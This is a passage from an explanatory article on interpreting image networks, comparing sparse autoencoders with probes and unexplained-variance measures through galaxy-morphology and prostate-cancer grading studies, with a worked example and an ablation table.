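Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number that measures how strongly that feature is present in an image. Training makes the sum match the activations as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, so researchers find out afterwards, usually by looking at the images in which a feature is strongest.

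In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) used an autoencoder to find features in networks that process galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope. One network had learned from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer a fixed tree of questions about each galaxy. In this network, the autoencoder found features for which the tree has no category, such as dust lanes in edge-on galaxies and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Even a network trained on human answers can therefore encode more than those answers describe. In a second network, trained without labels, the features responded mainly to image faults such as saturated stars.

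Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of the glands, using patterns numbered 3 to 5. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations of a large tissue-image network. About 48 features are active in any small patch of tissue. They named 69 of the features after six gland shapes and growth patterns, and trained a grading network that uses all 2,048.

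### Human concepts return with the names

The names in these studies still come from people. Zafeiriou and colleagues used images in which three pathologists had outlined nine predefined shapes. They trained the autoencoder further so that a small group of features could predict how many pathologists had marked each spot as a given shape, and they named those features after the shape. Three of the shapes got no usable group of features because the pathologists had marked them too rarely. The labels therefore limited what the researchers could name, much as they limit what a probe can find.

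The features that Wu and Walmsley report were new to the Galaxy Zoo tree, but astronomers already knew about them and had named dust lanes, for example, long before 2025. Wu and Walmsley concede that some of their other features remain hard to interpret. Their main measure of success also relies on the Galaxy Zoo categories. For each of the 64 most frequently active features, they took its strongest correlation with any Galaxy Zoo answer, and they counted a high average as good. A feature that matched nothing in the tree would lower this average, even if it were a real discovery. Schut and colleagues also relate the concepts they found to ones that people had already labelled.

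A probe study tests only for the concepts that researchers listed. A sparse autoencoder can also capture an unlisted concept as an unnamed feature. Researchers still have to name the feature themselves, but they can examine it later or remove it to see what changes.

### An auditor's question

Someone with a specific worry needs a predefined concept. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its cheque reader relies on stroke thickness, because some customers write with very fine pens. An autoencoder might spread thickness over several features, mix it with total ink, or fail to represent it. Wu and Walmsley themselves mention doubts about whether sparse autoencoders work well for concepts already known. With a thickness score, the bank can test a probe, thicken and thin the digits, and measure how the output changes.

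A formula also stays the same when the network changes, so the bank can apply it to next year's cheque reader and compare the results. Discovered features don't carry over so easily, because autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points can learn different features. Zafeiriou and colleagues ran their procedure seven times to check for this. For five of the six shapes, the accuracy of the named features changed by less than 0.01, but for the sixth it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. This check covers only features tied to the pathologists' labels, so the unnamed ones may vary more.

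Discovered concepts can also describe the network poorly. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven discovery methods on an object-recognition network, with five concepts per kind of object. They predicted the network's output from the concepts alone and measured how much probability went to the wrong answers, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The best method, a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.195 and the worst scored 0.932. ICE, another method, correctly predicted the network's top answer 98.9% of the time but still scored 0.628. These results give little reason to trust a discovered list without testing it, even though discovery methods are meant to avoid the bias of a fixed list.

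### What unexplained variance adds

A study can at least report how much of a layer its concepts leave out. For a list of scores, this means running the regression in the opposite direction from a probe, to predict each activation from all the scores together:

unexplained share = (squared prediction errors, summed over all units and images) / (squared distances from each unit's mean, summed the same way)

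If a layer has three units with variances of 4, 1 and 1, and the five scores for the digits explain 50% of the first, 90% of the second and none of the third, they account for 2.9 of the 6 units of variance. The unexplained share is 52%. Linear probes for all five scores could still have high R² values. A reader who sees only those values may assume the scores describe most of what the layer encodes. Reporting the unexplained share corrects that impression, as it did when Rane and colleagues applied ICON to skin classifiers.

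The researcher should measure this share on held-out images, since adding scores always reduces it on the images used for fitting. It also helps to recalculate the share after adding the digit's class to the list. If it falls from 70% to 20%, most of what the scores missed was related to the digit's class. If it stays near 70%, the layer encodes a good deal that neither the scores nor the class describes.

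Explaining most of the variance in a network's activations doesn't guarantee understanding them. Wu and Walmsley compared their autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. For the network trained on Galaxy Zoo, 64 principal components explained about 90% of the variance, while 64 sparse features from the autoencoder explained about 83%. But the principal components matched the Galaxy Zoo answers less well than the sparse features did, and they became unidentifiable after about the thirtieth.

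Variance is also a poor guide to what the network uses, since a feature that varies little can still determine the output. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore removed the named features for each cancer pattern and counted how many of the grading network's calls disappeared. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with the same number of features and active about as often.

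| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls for that pattern | Change with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For patterns 3 and 5, the grading network depends heavily on features that pathologists have named. For pattern 4, nearly half the calls remain after the named features are removed, so much of the evidence must lie in unnamed ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues kept the unnamed features in the model to avoid losing evidence that the labels don't yet cover. They attribute the pattern 4 result partly to a rare gland shape that belongs to the pattern but has no features named after it, so the next group of pathologists could start with that shape.
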